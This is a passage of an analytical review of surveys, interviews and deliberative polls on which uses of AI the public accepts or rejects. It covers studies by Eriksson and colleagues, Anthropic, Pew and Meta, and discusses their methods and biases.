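Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, tried to predict which uses of AI people find unacceptable. They listed 100 uses, half personal and half by organisations, and recruited 589 Americans through Prolific, representative by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant saw 12 uses and, for each one, said how much experience they had of it, ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability), and then rated its acceptability from 1 to 7. Average ratings ran from 1.31, for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant.

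The shares of people ticking the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability. Eriksson and colleagues reached this figure by predicting each use from a model fitted to the other 99, which guards against overfitting. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. For uses by organisations, which are the closest to Friis and Riley's occupations, unnaturalness had the largest effect. Acceptability fell by about 2.6 points as the share of people ticking it went from 0% to 100%. Benefit had no statistically significant effect for these uses.

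The 91.4% figure overstates how well anyone could forecast public reactions. People ticked the qualities just before rating the same uses, and someone who already dislikes an idea may tick "unnatural" and "dishonest" to match. Eriksson and colleagues tested for this by averaging the perceptions of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it, so that neither group could dominate. The five qualities then predicted 46.6%, which is still a lot. The true figure is probably between the two.

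People agreed with each other far more here than in WORKBank. Differences between uses accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, while differences between tasks accounted for about 5% in WORKBank. Some of this agreement is to be expected from a list that ranges from nuclear weapons to good manners. But the result also suggests that people share a view of the outer limits, even when they disagree about ordinary office work.

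In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues studied the objectors themselves. They first analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Moral language was about as common in headlines about AI as in those about genetically modified food and vaccines, and it rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Journalists write headlines, and a moral word in one may come from a quoted critic, so this is evidence about the public debate more than about public opinion.

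They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% of people opposed it outright. Most opponents said that their view would not change even if AI proved beneficial, that the amount of use made no difference, and that the use would be wrong everywhere. Psychologists treat such answers as signs of moral conviction. In an earlier version of the preprint, which covered four uses, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI art, AI companions and legal AI, but not for the fourth use. People who moralised one use also tended to moralise the others, and a single underlying score for each person described the answers best.

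This fits with the findings of Eriksson and colleagues. The number of people who object depends heavily on what the AI is used for, and a person's general moral stance towards AI strongly affects whether they object. The people who give clergy a 7 for repugnance may therefore also be giving high scores to several other occupations.

### What would change people's minds

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, let people name their own conditions for supporting or opposing an AI use. Their 197 participants, also from Prolific, each judged either AI in five jobs or AI for five health purposes, such as medical advice and meal planning. For each use, they said whether the AI should be developed, gave a reason, and completed a sentence about when they would take the opposite view. Of the 100 people who judged jobs, 83 favoured developing an AI IT support specialist, 52 an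 AI lawyer and 38 an AI elementary school teacher.

For the jobs, 45% of the conditions concerned effects on society, such as lawyers losing their work, and 43% concerned how well the system functions. For the health uses, 37% concerned social effects and 53% concerned function. GPT-4o sorted the answers and matched human judges least well on social effects, so the narrow lead among jobs means little. The size of the category still matters, because nearly half of the conditions for jobs were about consequences for other people, a kind of objection that Friis and Riley's two categories leave out.

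Only about 7% of the answers named no condition. That seems to contradict *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, in which most opponents said nothing would change their minds. The 7% includes people who were in favour, but the difference is probably mainly due to how the questions were asked. Mun and colleagues asked people to finish a sentence like "should be developed if...", which is hard to do without naming a condition, so their format will find too few people who say "never". Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with statements of absolute opposition. Agreeing is an easy way to express strong dislike, so that format will find too many.

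Some of the conditions people set for accepting AI still ruled out automation. One participant would accept AI for deciding who qualifies for government support if it only read and screened applications and made no decisions, which amounts to accepting augmentation but refusing automation.

People's reasons are also an unreliable guide. Mun and colleagues sorted them into cost-benefit reasoning and rule-based reasoning, which treats the act itself as right or wrong. Rule-based reasons were most common for the two least accepted jobs, teacher (30%) and lawyer (22%). But one of their examples of rule-based reasoning, "Humans need human interactions in order to learn properly", is a claim about how children learn, which evidence could disprove. Conversely, in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, people with moral objections typically defended them in practical terms. A teacher who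 says that AI makes mistakes may still object to using it in a classroom even if it made none.

Asking only about principle would not solve the problem. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey on military AI, measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons with three statements, one of them that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. It acknowledges that such statements are poorly suited to measuring objections that depend on results, for which a survey would have to vary the weapon's performance, its legality or the harm to civilians. Combining an imagined improvement with a repugnance scale, as Friis and Riley do, is therefore a sound basic design, though a third scenario in which nobody loses their job would improve it.

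### Whether "never" lasts

Friis and Riley define principled objections as ones that persist regardless of how capable AI becomes. But they questioned each person only once, so respondents were predicting whether their own objections would persist. Critics argue that people cannot know how they will feel about a technology they have never used. Few Americans have been counselled by an AI therapist that is better than a human one, and hardly any have left a child in the care of an AI.

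The best evidence that the objections last comes from the final study in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. The team invited one group of earlier participants back after 75 days and another after 573 days, and gave them a task in which using AI would help. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used AI 42% less, so the earlier answers predicted behaviour, for some people more than a year and a half later. But the result only compares people with each other. If everyone had become more relaxed about AI in those 573 days, the strongest objectors could still have used it least. The study also can't show that moral conviction caused the avoidance, since people who moralise AI may have less practice with it.

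BizBeat, from the National University of Singapore, describes an experiment in which people heard a sermon on the Tao Te Ching from either a robot or a human priest. Of those who heard the robot, 18% were willing to circulate a flyer for the temple, compared with 30% of those who heard the priest. Meeting a robot preacher evidently didn't win people over, though they heard only one sermon.

However, Eriksson and colleagues found that people with experience of a particular use accepted it more, with a typical correlation of 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses by organisations. They also saw it as less unnatural, even though unnaturalness is the objection that looks most like a fixed principle. But people who like an idea are more likely to try it, so acceptance may lead to experience rather than the reverse. The correlation for organisations' uses is more informative, because people often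 have no choice about those.

Moral objections can fade or grow over time. Christians long condemned lending at interest and now take out mortgages, whereas the sale of human beings went from ordinary commerce to an abomination. Familiarity with machines does not always make people more accepting of them, since Europeans grew less comfortable with robots at work between 2012 and 2017. Whether an objection will last is also separate from whether it is a good one. Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that a principled stand against AI could be reasonable and then asks whether it actually is. On present evidence, an answer of "never" is best read as a strong current preference that only weakly predicts what people will accept later.

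Repeating Friis and Riley's survey would be a good start, because AI has improved a great deal since 2025. If people accurately predicted how their views would change, support under "current capabilities" should be rising from 30% of occupations towards 58%, while support for the 113 or so refused occupations should stay the same. Those refused occupations have about 2,800 ratings in total, so a second survey of the same size could detect a change of roughly 3 points in their average support. Some occupations were on the refused list because they happened to draw hostile raters, and these will look more acceptable the second time even if nobody has changed their mind. The researchers could avoid this bias by using half of the original raters to choose the list and the other half to set the baseline.

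A repeat survey would still not show whether encountering the technology changes people's views. To test this, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after AI enters a role they had called off-limits, in places where someone else decided the timing. For example, if a health service introduced AI counselling in some districts a year before others, researchers could compare how repugnance scores changed in the two groups over that year. A fall only in the districts with AI counselling would support the critics. If scores stayed level in both groups, even among people who had used the service and found it good, the objection would deserve to be called principled.

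## Polls and mass interviews on the uses people want

WORKBank and the survey by Friis and Riley both named a piece of work and asked whether AI should do it. This method doesn't show which uses people care about most, and it can't turn up uses the researchers didn't think to list. Broader polls can show what people care about most by asking them to choose among many possible benefits of AI, while open interviews can bring up unlisted uses because people describe the benefits in their own words. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has run a very large study of each kind. Because the company sells AI, it has an interest in what people say they want from the technology.

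### Hopes picked from a list

Anthropic (2026) published the first results of its Public Record survey in June 2026. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents chose their top three from a list of 17 hopes for AI. Curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's came first, with 48%, and helping people with disabilities second, with 36%. Technological progress and making life easier in general tied at 23%. Hopes in which AI might replace human contact, such as therapy and reducing loneliness, came last.

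If everyone had picked three hopes at random, each would have got about 18%. Cures and help for disabled people scored far above that, and making life easier scored only a little above it. The 13 hopes outside the top four can have averaged only about 13%. The question measures priority, so a low rank doesn't mean people are against something. A person who would be delighted to have an AI therapist, but has three hopes that matter more, adds nothing to therapy's score.

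Respondents who chose cures also didn't have to say what they would give up for them in taxes, privacy or jobs, and hardly anyone opposes curing cancer. Curing a disease is a goal that takes thousands of tasks to reach, from reading papers to running trials, and the scientists who do those tasks may want to keep some for themselves. The poll can help a research funder choose a direction, but a product designer would still have to find out which tasks to automate.

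Polls that Anthropic didn't run suggest that the enthusiasm for medical research is real. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, from a University of Pennsylvania survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research and discoveries over the next ten years, and 16% expected it to be bad. But only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, while 42% expected a negative one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reported in September 2026 that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs, and that they wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Both polls measured what people expect from AI rather than which uses they want, though people who expect it to lead to medical discoveries probably want those discoveries.

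People also seem to expect the good and bad uses to arrive together. In May, CBS News (2026) asked which uses of AI the companies behind it are trying to encourage. Scientific and medical advances were named by 71% of respondents and making tasks easier by 68%, but 78% named replacing human workers and 78% named giving the companies more power.

Anthropic warns against comparing the 48% who chose cures with the 64% in the Public Record who worry about job loss. Respondents could choose only three hopes, but they could flag as many of 20 possible harms as they liked, and Anthropic counted anyone who was at least "somewhat worried". The two figures therefore don't show that fear outweighs hope.

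### Reluctance about one's own job

For the Public Record, YouGov asked respondents how well AI could do each of 14 workplace tasks today, and how much AI involvement they would prefer in each task in their own job. They rated AI most capable at research, where 75% said it was as good as humans or better, and least capable at service and support, where 44% said so. For most of the tasks, a majority wanted no AI in their own job. Nearly half wanted none even for the tasks where people thought AI most capable, such as research and data analysis.

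Three quarters of respondents rate AI at least as good as a human at research, and nearly half want none of it in their job. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth hold both views. Making AI better at research is unlikely to win them over, since they already think it is good enough. Some may object on principle. Others may fear for their jobs or enjoy doing the research themselves, and in WORKBank both were associated with less desire for automation.

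The reluctance is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because respondents got the same list of tasks whatever their job. A roofer who never analyses data may have answered that he wants no AI involvement in data analysis, but we can't infer his view of AI from that. WORKBank avoided this problem by asking workers only about tasks they do. The Public Record also worded its question more broadly, asking about any AI *involvement*, including help, so a refusal there is stronger than a low score for complete automation in WORKBank.

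Anthropic reports that acceptance and perceived ability move "in lockstep", with people more willing to use AI in the kinds of work where they think it is more competent. This agrees with Lubars and Tan, who found that trust in AI's ability was the best predictor of willingness to delegate. The correlation doesn't show that acceptance will grow as AI improves, though. People who already use AI for research have seen it do research well, so using it may raise their opinion of it as much as their opinion leads them to use it. A pattern across 14 kinds of work also doesn't show that any individual would become more willing over time.

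Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in Gallup's 2026 survey with Bentley University, after two years of improvement. The decline was largest among young adults and included views of AI's effect on jobs and its use by businesses. AI has become much more capable since the end of 2025, so the decline is rough evidence that attitudes don't depend on ability alone. Anthropic plans to repeat the Public Record regularly, and the next wave could show whether people now rate AI's ability higher and still want less of it at work.

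### Health care, with and without a human check

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked about health care in terms closer to real decisions. For each of eight tasks, people could accept AI working alone, accept it only if a human did the final review, or want AI to have no part. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports the answers of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Pew Research Center, 2026) uses a survey from the same dates to report whether people think a doctor's office should tell them that it is using AI. The table combines the two sets of answers.

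| Task | Openness to AI | Want to be told |
|---|---|---|
| Translating for patients | 52% with human review, 26% without; 12% want no AI | – |
| Scheduling appointments | A solid majority, most often with review | 56% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 86% of upper-income adults, 59% of lower-income adults | 64% |
| Explaining lab results | About half or more, with review | 80% |
| Analysing scans | About half or more, with review | 81% |
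| Making a diagnosis | Little support for AI without review | 81% |
| Deciding insurance claims | 5% without review; 46% want no AI | – |

Seventy-two percent of respondents want to know if software is taking notes during an appointment, which is in the middle of the range for the uses polled. Hospitals that install it to help their nurses should consider posting a sign to tell patients.

People want more human control, and more notice, as the stakes rise. But even for scheduling, more people wanted a final human check than wanted AI to do the job alone. This preference is hard to take literally, because booking software saves little time if a receptionist has to look over every appointment. Review was the middle of three options, and respondents gave up nothing by choosing it, so some may have picked it as a safe compromise. Respondents may also have pictured anything from a full second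 reading of a scan to a click on "approve".

People are often glad to hand over paperwork, but insurance claims are an exception. Deciding a claim is largely paperwork, yet more than nine times as many people wanted no AI involved as would let AI decide alone. One explanation is that the insurer would own the AI and saves money whenever a claim is denied. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* gives some support for this.

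According to that 2026 summary from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, at least half of respondents had little or no confidence in how insurers, AI companies and the government handle AI in health care, while only a quarter said the same of doctors. If this distrust is why people refuse, putting someone they trust in charge of the AI might change their minds, but better AI or a softer moral attitude would not.

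When Pew asked about people's own care in general terms, the answers were more negative. If their provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment, 60% would be uncomfortable and 30% comfortable. "Relied" may have suggested a doctor who defers to the software, which would explain why the same public is fairly open to AI reading scans under supervision. The figures from this one survey that could be quoted as "support for AI in medicine" range from 5% to 78%.

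Overall views on whether AI will improve patients' health have barely moved since 2022, with 37% now expecting better outcomes and 36% worse, but younger and older adults have moved in opposite directions. The share of adults under 30 expecting worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45%, while the share of over-65s expecting better ones rose from 34% to 42%. Views differ even more by income, with 55% of upper-income adults expecting better health from AI, compared with 25% of lower-income adults.

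People make a similar distinction outside medicine. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, based on a March 2026 survey of 2,500 adults, found them comfortable with AI doing impersonal or boring tasks such as proofreading and searching online. Majorities were uncomfortable with it making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. All four would directly affect respondents as patients, clients or passengers. An editor, by contrast, might object to AI proofreading because she wants to keep that work.

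### A magic wand and 80,508 answers

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude instructed to act as the interviewer. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The AI interviewer asked a fixed set of questions and wrote its own follow-ups based on each person's answers. The central question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The interviewer then asked what having this would make possible. Many people who had started with productivity now gave a different kind of answer. For example, someone who wanted to automate emails might turn out to want more time with their family.

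Claude also sorted the transcripts, giving each person one main hope:

| Main hope | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Handing over routine work to concentrate on harder problems |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Self-understanding, health, coaching, companionship |
| Life management | 13.5% | Schedules, organisation, a lighter mental load |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Time for family, hobbies and rest |
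| Financial independence | 9.7% | Income, investments, economic security |
| Societal transformation | 9.4% | Disease, poverty, climate, inequality |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Starting and growing a business |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Skills, knowledge, personal teaching |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Games, films, music, books |

About a third of people mainly wanted relief from something that weighed on them, counting the categories of life management, time freedom and financial independence together. An American healthcare worker who gets 100 to 150 text messages a day from doctors and nurses said AI had taken away the pressure of documentation, leaving more patience for the nurses and more time to explain things to patients' families. This answer identifies the task, why the worker wanted rid of it and how the worker used the time, details that ticking one of 17 hopes on a list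 could not have conveyed.

Open interviews also turn up uses that a preset list might miss. A person in Ukraine who cannot speak had built a text-to-speech program with Claude to talk with friends at nearly normal speed. People who have trouble planning and finishing things described using AI as a kind of external memory. People in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America were more likely to want help starting a business, often because they had no access to investors or staff. Life management was especially popular in North America and Oceania. East Asians stood out for wanting personal transformation (19%) and financial independence (15%), and some linked financial independence to supporting their parents.

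Some people wanted things that a chatbot cannot do. One respondent in Germany thought AI should clean the windows and empty the dishwasher so that they could paint and write poetry, and added, "Right now it's exactly the other way around." Anthropic quotes this among the 18.9% of answers in which AI had not delivered what the person hoped for. The complaint is consistent with BEHAVIOR-1K, where scrubbing the bathroom floor topped the list of chores for robots, and with the worry of Ranjit and colleagues that AI is moving into enjoyable work. A survey that covers only computer tasks, as WORKBank does, could not have recorded this wish for help with housework.

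### How sorting shapes the result

The percentages from the 80,508 interviews depend on the sorting rules. The most important rule was that each person was counted under a single main hope. Under that rule, time freedom was the main hope of 11.1% of people, but when Anthropic counted everyone who discussed saving time as a benefit anywhere in the interview, the figure was 50%. Both figures are correct, and either could be reported as the share of people who want AI to save them time.

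The categories also describe what people want out of life, and often leave out the task to be automated. Someone who wants to automate emails to see more of their children and someone who wants to automate bookkeeping to go hiking may both be counted under "time freedom". To compare the interviews with data on where AI is used, researchers would have to go back to the transcripts and record the tasks. The follow-up question makes this worse because it deliberately asks for the purpose behind the task. The answer people give before that question may be more useful to a designer deciding what to build.

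The apparent demand for AI companionship depends heavily on how it is counted. In the Public Record, therapy and reducing loneliness came last. In the interviews, support with mental health made up 21% of the personal transformation group and romantic connection 5%, or about 2.9% and 0.7% of everyone interviewed. Few people in either study put such uses first. But when the interviewer asked what AI had already done towards people's hopes, 6.1% mainly named emotional support, and 16% discussed it as a benefit somewhere in the interview. This suggests that a fair number of people can come to value a use that hardly anyone asks for in advance. Relying on AI for emotional support can also do harm, as when one South Korean user lost a friend after confiding in Claude instead.

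### Three questions, three kinds of answer

The studies seem to show that Americans choosing from a list want cures, people speaking freely want relief in their own lives, and people asked about their own job don't want AI involved in it. A designer who runs only one of these surveys will get a partial answer. The format of the question is only one of several reasons for these differences.

The difference is clearest for cures. From the list, 48% chose curing disease, but in the interviews all of societal transformation, which includes disease, poverty and climate, came to 9.4%. Much of that fivefold gap comes from counting, since people could choose three hopes from the list, while Claude assigned each interviewee only one. If each of the three choices counts as a third of a person, curing disease gets 16% of the total, less than twice the interview figure. Wording explains some of the rest,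 because the interviews asked what AI would do "for you", which invites a personal answer, while the list's "hopes for AI" can include hopes for other people. The interviewees were also Claude users from around the world, whereas the list was given to a cross-section of Americans.

Prompting also has a large effect on people's answers. When shown a list of concerns, 56% said they were at least somewhat worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves. In the interviews, where people had to raise the subject themselves, 16.3% mentioned a similar fear. For worries about jobs, the figures were 64% and 22.3%. Lists remind people of things they care about but would not have thought of that day, and also of things they hardly care about, while an open question misses both.

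A cheap experiment could separate these causes. Researchers could give half of a random sample of the public the list and the other half the open question, asking everyone for a single hope. Within each half, they could ask some people what AI should do "for you" and others what it should do "for people". If people still chose cures from the list much more often than they named them in the open question, the list format would be the cause.

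Until someone does this, it makes sense to match the question to the decision. A government dividing up a research budget spends public money on shared goals, so it needs a representative poll, preferably one that makes people trade goals against each other. A company looking for a product learns more from interviews, which reveal specific annoyances it could remove. An employer about to install AI has to ask the staff about their own tasks, because support for curing cancer doesn't show whether the accounts department wants help with invoices. The methods also work well in sequence, since interviews can supply a list of wishes and a poll can then show how many people share each one.

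### Who answered and who paid

The interviews reached only people who had a Claude account and were willing to talk to an AI. Anthropic acknowledges that these were active users who already found the product valuable, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns. Because the 80,508 participants were volunteers, the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about a third of a percentage point, doesn't apply. Adding more volunteers of the same kind would not make the sample more representative. Claude rated 67% of the participants as positive about AI overall, a far more positive result than the Annenberg poll found among Americans.

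The Public Record gives some idea of who the interviews left out. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home, and these people were more often young, male, urban and college-educated. Nearly two thirds said they took up new technology early, compared with 30% of the public. Researchers can learn a great deal about what AI is good for from tens of thousands of interviews with enthusiasts, but very little about what would make a sceptic want it. The interviews also covered their 159 countries unevenly. Nearly half came from North America and Western Europe, and about 2,000 came from sub-Saharan Africa, from people who are unlikely to be typical of their countries.

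The Public Record itself includes non-users and has quotas for age, gender, education and race in every state, which makes it a much better guide to public opinion. But YouGov draws on an online panel, so people who avoid the internet, and perhaps AI with it, could not take part. Pew recruits its panel by sampling home addresses and interviewed 126 people by telephone, so its survey may well be more representative, even though its sample is one fifteenth the size.

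Sponsorship is harder to allow for. Anthropic chose the questions in both studies, and in the interviews it used its own product to ask them, sort the answers and help pick the quotations. It concluded that the interviews "reinforced the importance of work we're already doing", a conclusion one would expect a company to reach. Asking people for their top three hopes also assumes they have some. But Anthropic published unflattering results too, such as the reluctance to have AI at work and the finding that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Those findings deserve more confidence than the flattering ones, although the hope for cures is also supported by polls from organisations with no product to sell. The nine categories of hope have no such outside check, and they would be more convincing if another team sorted the same transcripts and got similar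 numbers.

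## What people say after they have learned and deliberated

Many people who answer a survey about AI have never thought about the question before, and their answers may reflect a recent headline more than a settled view. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a harsher criticism from sociologists, who call public opinion an artefact that pollsters create by demanding answers to questions they have framed themselves. One remedy is to give a sample of the public information about the topic and time to debate it with each other, and then ask them again.

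### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it could consider an issue properly. Meta uses the method in its "Community Forums", which it runs with Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes step by step the October 2023 forum on how chatbots should treat their users.

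1. Find a sample. YouGov surveyed about 16,300 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 were interested in taking part.
2. Ask the questions once. People rated 38 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).
3. Set aside a control group. The organisers invited 3,974 people to deliberate and assigned another 1,502 only to answer the two surveys.
4. Brief the participants. They received background material with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee had checked.
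5. Let them talk in small groups, which Meta puts at eight to ten people. Software ran the video calls, managed the queue of speakers, nudged quiet members and stepped in when someone was rude.
6. Bring in experts. Each group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views.
7. Ask the same questions again. In the end, 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls completed the second survey.

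Views of AI can shift within weeks without any deliberation, so only changes beyond those in the control group can be attributed to the event.

A citizens' assembly, or a smaller citizens' jury, also briefs a cross-section of the public, but its members write their own recommendations instead of rating a list. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses, 734 people filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and free to attend. Forty people then met for four days. They questioned experts and two members of parliament, voted on which issues mattered most, and edited the final wording together.

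### What changed at Meta's forum

When discussing romance and relationships, Meta's participants came closest to saying what AI should not do. The table shows the percentage in favour of each proposal before and after deliberation.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Allow any use, including romance, if users are informed | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
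| Allow any legal use, informed or not | 65 → 64 | 50 → 47 | 50 → 48 | 46 → 42 |
| Let people use AI in their relationships without telling the other person | 35 → 29 | 21 → 18 | 16 → 19 | 26 → 26 |

Most of these figures hardly moved. The largest change was in Germany, where support for letting informed users have a romance with a chatbot rose by 11 points. Over the same weekend, the share answering "do not know" fell from 13% to 5%, while opposition stayed at about 50%. Deliberation seems mainly to have helped undecided Germans form an opinion, rather than changed opponents' minds. The German participants had started about a point more opposed than the controls on the ten-point scale, so part of the rise may be a drift back towards the average.

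The change among participants differed significantly from the change among controls on seven proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. With about 36 comparisons per country, roughly two would reach significance by chance, so the American result is only slightly better than chance. Support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 1.1 points in Brazil and 0.6 in the United States, relative to controls. This shift is more convincing because it was the largest in both countries, which deliberated separately.

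Chang and colleagues argue that opinions that didn't change are also worth knowing, since people kept them after hearing the counter-arguments. That is fair, but because Americans' opinions on chatbot romance barely changed, Meta could have learned nearly the same thing from an ordinary poll for much less money.

Some people still supported conflicting proposals after a weekend of discussion. In Germany, 78% wanted to limit chatbots to friendship and 37% would let informed users have a romance with one. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% backed both. People rated each proposal separately and didn't have to choose between them.

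Meta reports in *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* that the forum's results influenced what its chatbots remember, how it notifies users about AI, and its choice of a more neutral default style. Its account doesn't mention romance, although at least 73% of participants in every country wanted chatbots to stop at friendship. Outsiders can't tell from this account which decisions Meta would have made anyway.

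### From chatbots to agents

Later forums dealt with AI agents, which brought them closer to the question of which tasks to hand over. Meta's forum in October 2024 brought together 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, participants were less comfortable with agents completing tasks alone if they couldn't see what the agents were doing. In November 2025 Stanford ran a forum for six companies (Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal) with 503 people in the United States and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if the user had to approve the final action.

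This agrees with Pew's finding that Americans want more human control over AI in health care as the stakes rise. It also has the same gap, because "medical task" covers both ordering a repeat prescription and choosing a cancer treatment, and a company could not tell from the forum which of the two to automate. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* also reports that people supported agents for repetitive tasks, but it does not name any product that changed as a result.

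Assemblies have mostly kept to general principles too. The Swiss participants called for a federal AI office, a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for human-made work. They summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master" and did not want AI to make decisions in their place. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that a jury of 24 people met over several months in 2024 and recommended strong legislation to ensure the ethical use of AI in health care. The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, which collect views on AI from people in many countries, are similarly broad. In the project's *Democracy and AI*, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their local elected representatives, but this result doesn't show which kinds of decisions they had in mind.

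### Three studies of particular uses

A few exercises covered specific tasks. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, ran a deliberative poll with a control group on using AI in decisions about where to relocate refugees, a welfare-to-work programme, and parole. Participants were more supportive overall once they knew more about these uses. This is striking because people in other studies want to keep high-stakes decisions like parole from machines. However, the overall result may hide differences between the three uses.

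Nesta, a British innovation foundation, asked the public about two products. The first was Consult, which a government team built to sort the public's replies to official consultations into themes. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* describes 18 workshops with 144 people in May and June 2025, of about three and a half hours each. Participants watched short videos on AI, on how officials sort replies today, and on how the tool works, then discussed its benefits, risks and safeguards. By the end, 60% felt positive about the tool and 18% negative, but only 45% thought its benefits outweighed its risks.

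The second was Magic Notes, which records social workers' meetings and drafts their case notes. In Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*, 83% of 101 members of the public felt positive about it, as did 75% of 36 people who receive social care. Nesta found no statistically significant differences between the two groups' answers, but with only 36 care users, a gap would have to be about 16 points wide to be significant. In the recorded discussions, care users were more likely to complain about mistakes in today's handwritten notes, and they wanted to help test and review the new ones.

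People were keener on AI in social care than on AI that sorts paperwork for officials. One reason may be that more of them were dissatisfied with social care as it is (60%) than with consultations (43%). Participants also heard that 93% of social workers in pilot studies valued Magic Notes. "If they see the benefit, that's the main thing," said one of several participants who, though speaking as citizens, deferred to the workers' judgment.

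These workshops produced detail that no general forum did. Participants had doubts about recording meetings with children or victims of abuse, and they worried that overworked staff would stop checking the tool's drafts. One manager said they would hand out five extra cases if the tool freed up time. Beam, which makes Magic Notes, replied that practitioners can dictate notes after a meeting when recording isn't appropriate, and that it was developing further training. The government team accepted Nesta's recommendations on Consult and was already testing alternatives to OpenAI's model, which had worried participants.

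Nesta asked how people felt about each tool only at the end, so there are no earlier answers to compare with the headline figures of 60% and 83%. It also reports that 85% (for Consult) and 89% (for Magic Notes) considered human oversight a necessary safeguard, but it had asked them to choose up to three safeguards that mattered most. Their answers show that oversight is the public's priority, but not that people would reject a tool without it.

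### Whether opinions move for good reasons

A control group can show that an event changed people's minds, but not why. Defenders of deliberative polling argue that people change their views because they learn. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which judges chatbots' influence on people against deliberative polls, cites research finding that participants often gain knowledge, shift their opinions substantially, and become less polarised on complex policy questions that are not mainly about identity.

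Participants in Meta's forum learned about chatbots. The share of Americans who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up, rose from 34% to 50%, and in Germany it rose from 40% to 60%. But this doesn't prove that learning changed their minds, because they also talked to strangers for a weekend and some tried the technology. The share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71%, and using a chatbot could explain a change of mind as well as any argument could.

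People might also have gone along with their group. Chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together, which could reflect either persuasion or conformity. But other gaps widened. In Brazil, men became slightly keener on humanlike chatbots and women less keen, widening the gap between them from 7 to 14 points. With about 170 people of each sex, this could be chance, but it isn't what one would expect if everyone were just moving towards the middle.

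Another worry is that briefings steer people towards AI. Participants became more favourable to AI in every country at Meta's forum, in the Swiss assembly and in the poll by Arnesen and colleagues. In Nesta's workshops, trust in the public sector to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45% in the first pilot and from 46% to 58% in the second. Information may dispel unfounded fears, but the people providing it often had a stake in AI. A professor at the AI centre that hosted the Swiss assembly gave its introductory talk, and the makers of both British tools reviewed the video scripts about their own products, alongside Nesta's staff and an AI expert.

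Participants gave high marks for neutrality, including 9.8 out of 11 for the Swiss hosts, but this is weak reassurance because people can't notice an argument that nobody told them. Their willingness to disagree is better evidence. More than three quarters were still concerned about people manipulating Consult after hearing how the government team planned to prevent it. Support for secretly using past conversations also fell, which is not what a company that wants data might want. The briefings were evidently not straightforward advertising, but only an experiment that gives different groups different briefings could show how much the briefings affect people's views.

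There is less evidence on whether the changes last. Nesta took its final measurements before people went home, and Chang and colleagues surveyed participants once after the event. Meta nevertheless writes that the 2023 results can give "lasting direction". They may, but people formed those views about the chatbots of 2023, and nobody has shown that they kept them even for a few months. A later survey is feasible, since Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues got some of their participants back after 573 days.

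### Who turns up, and who sets the menu

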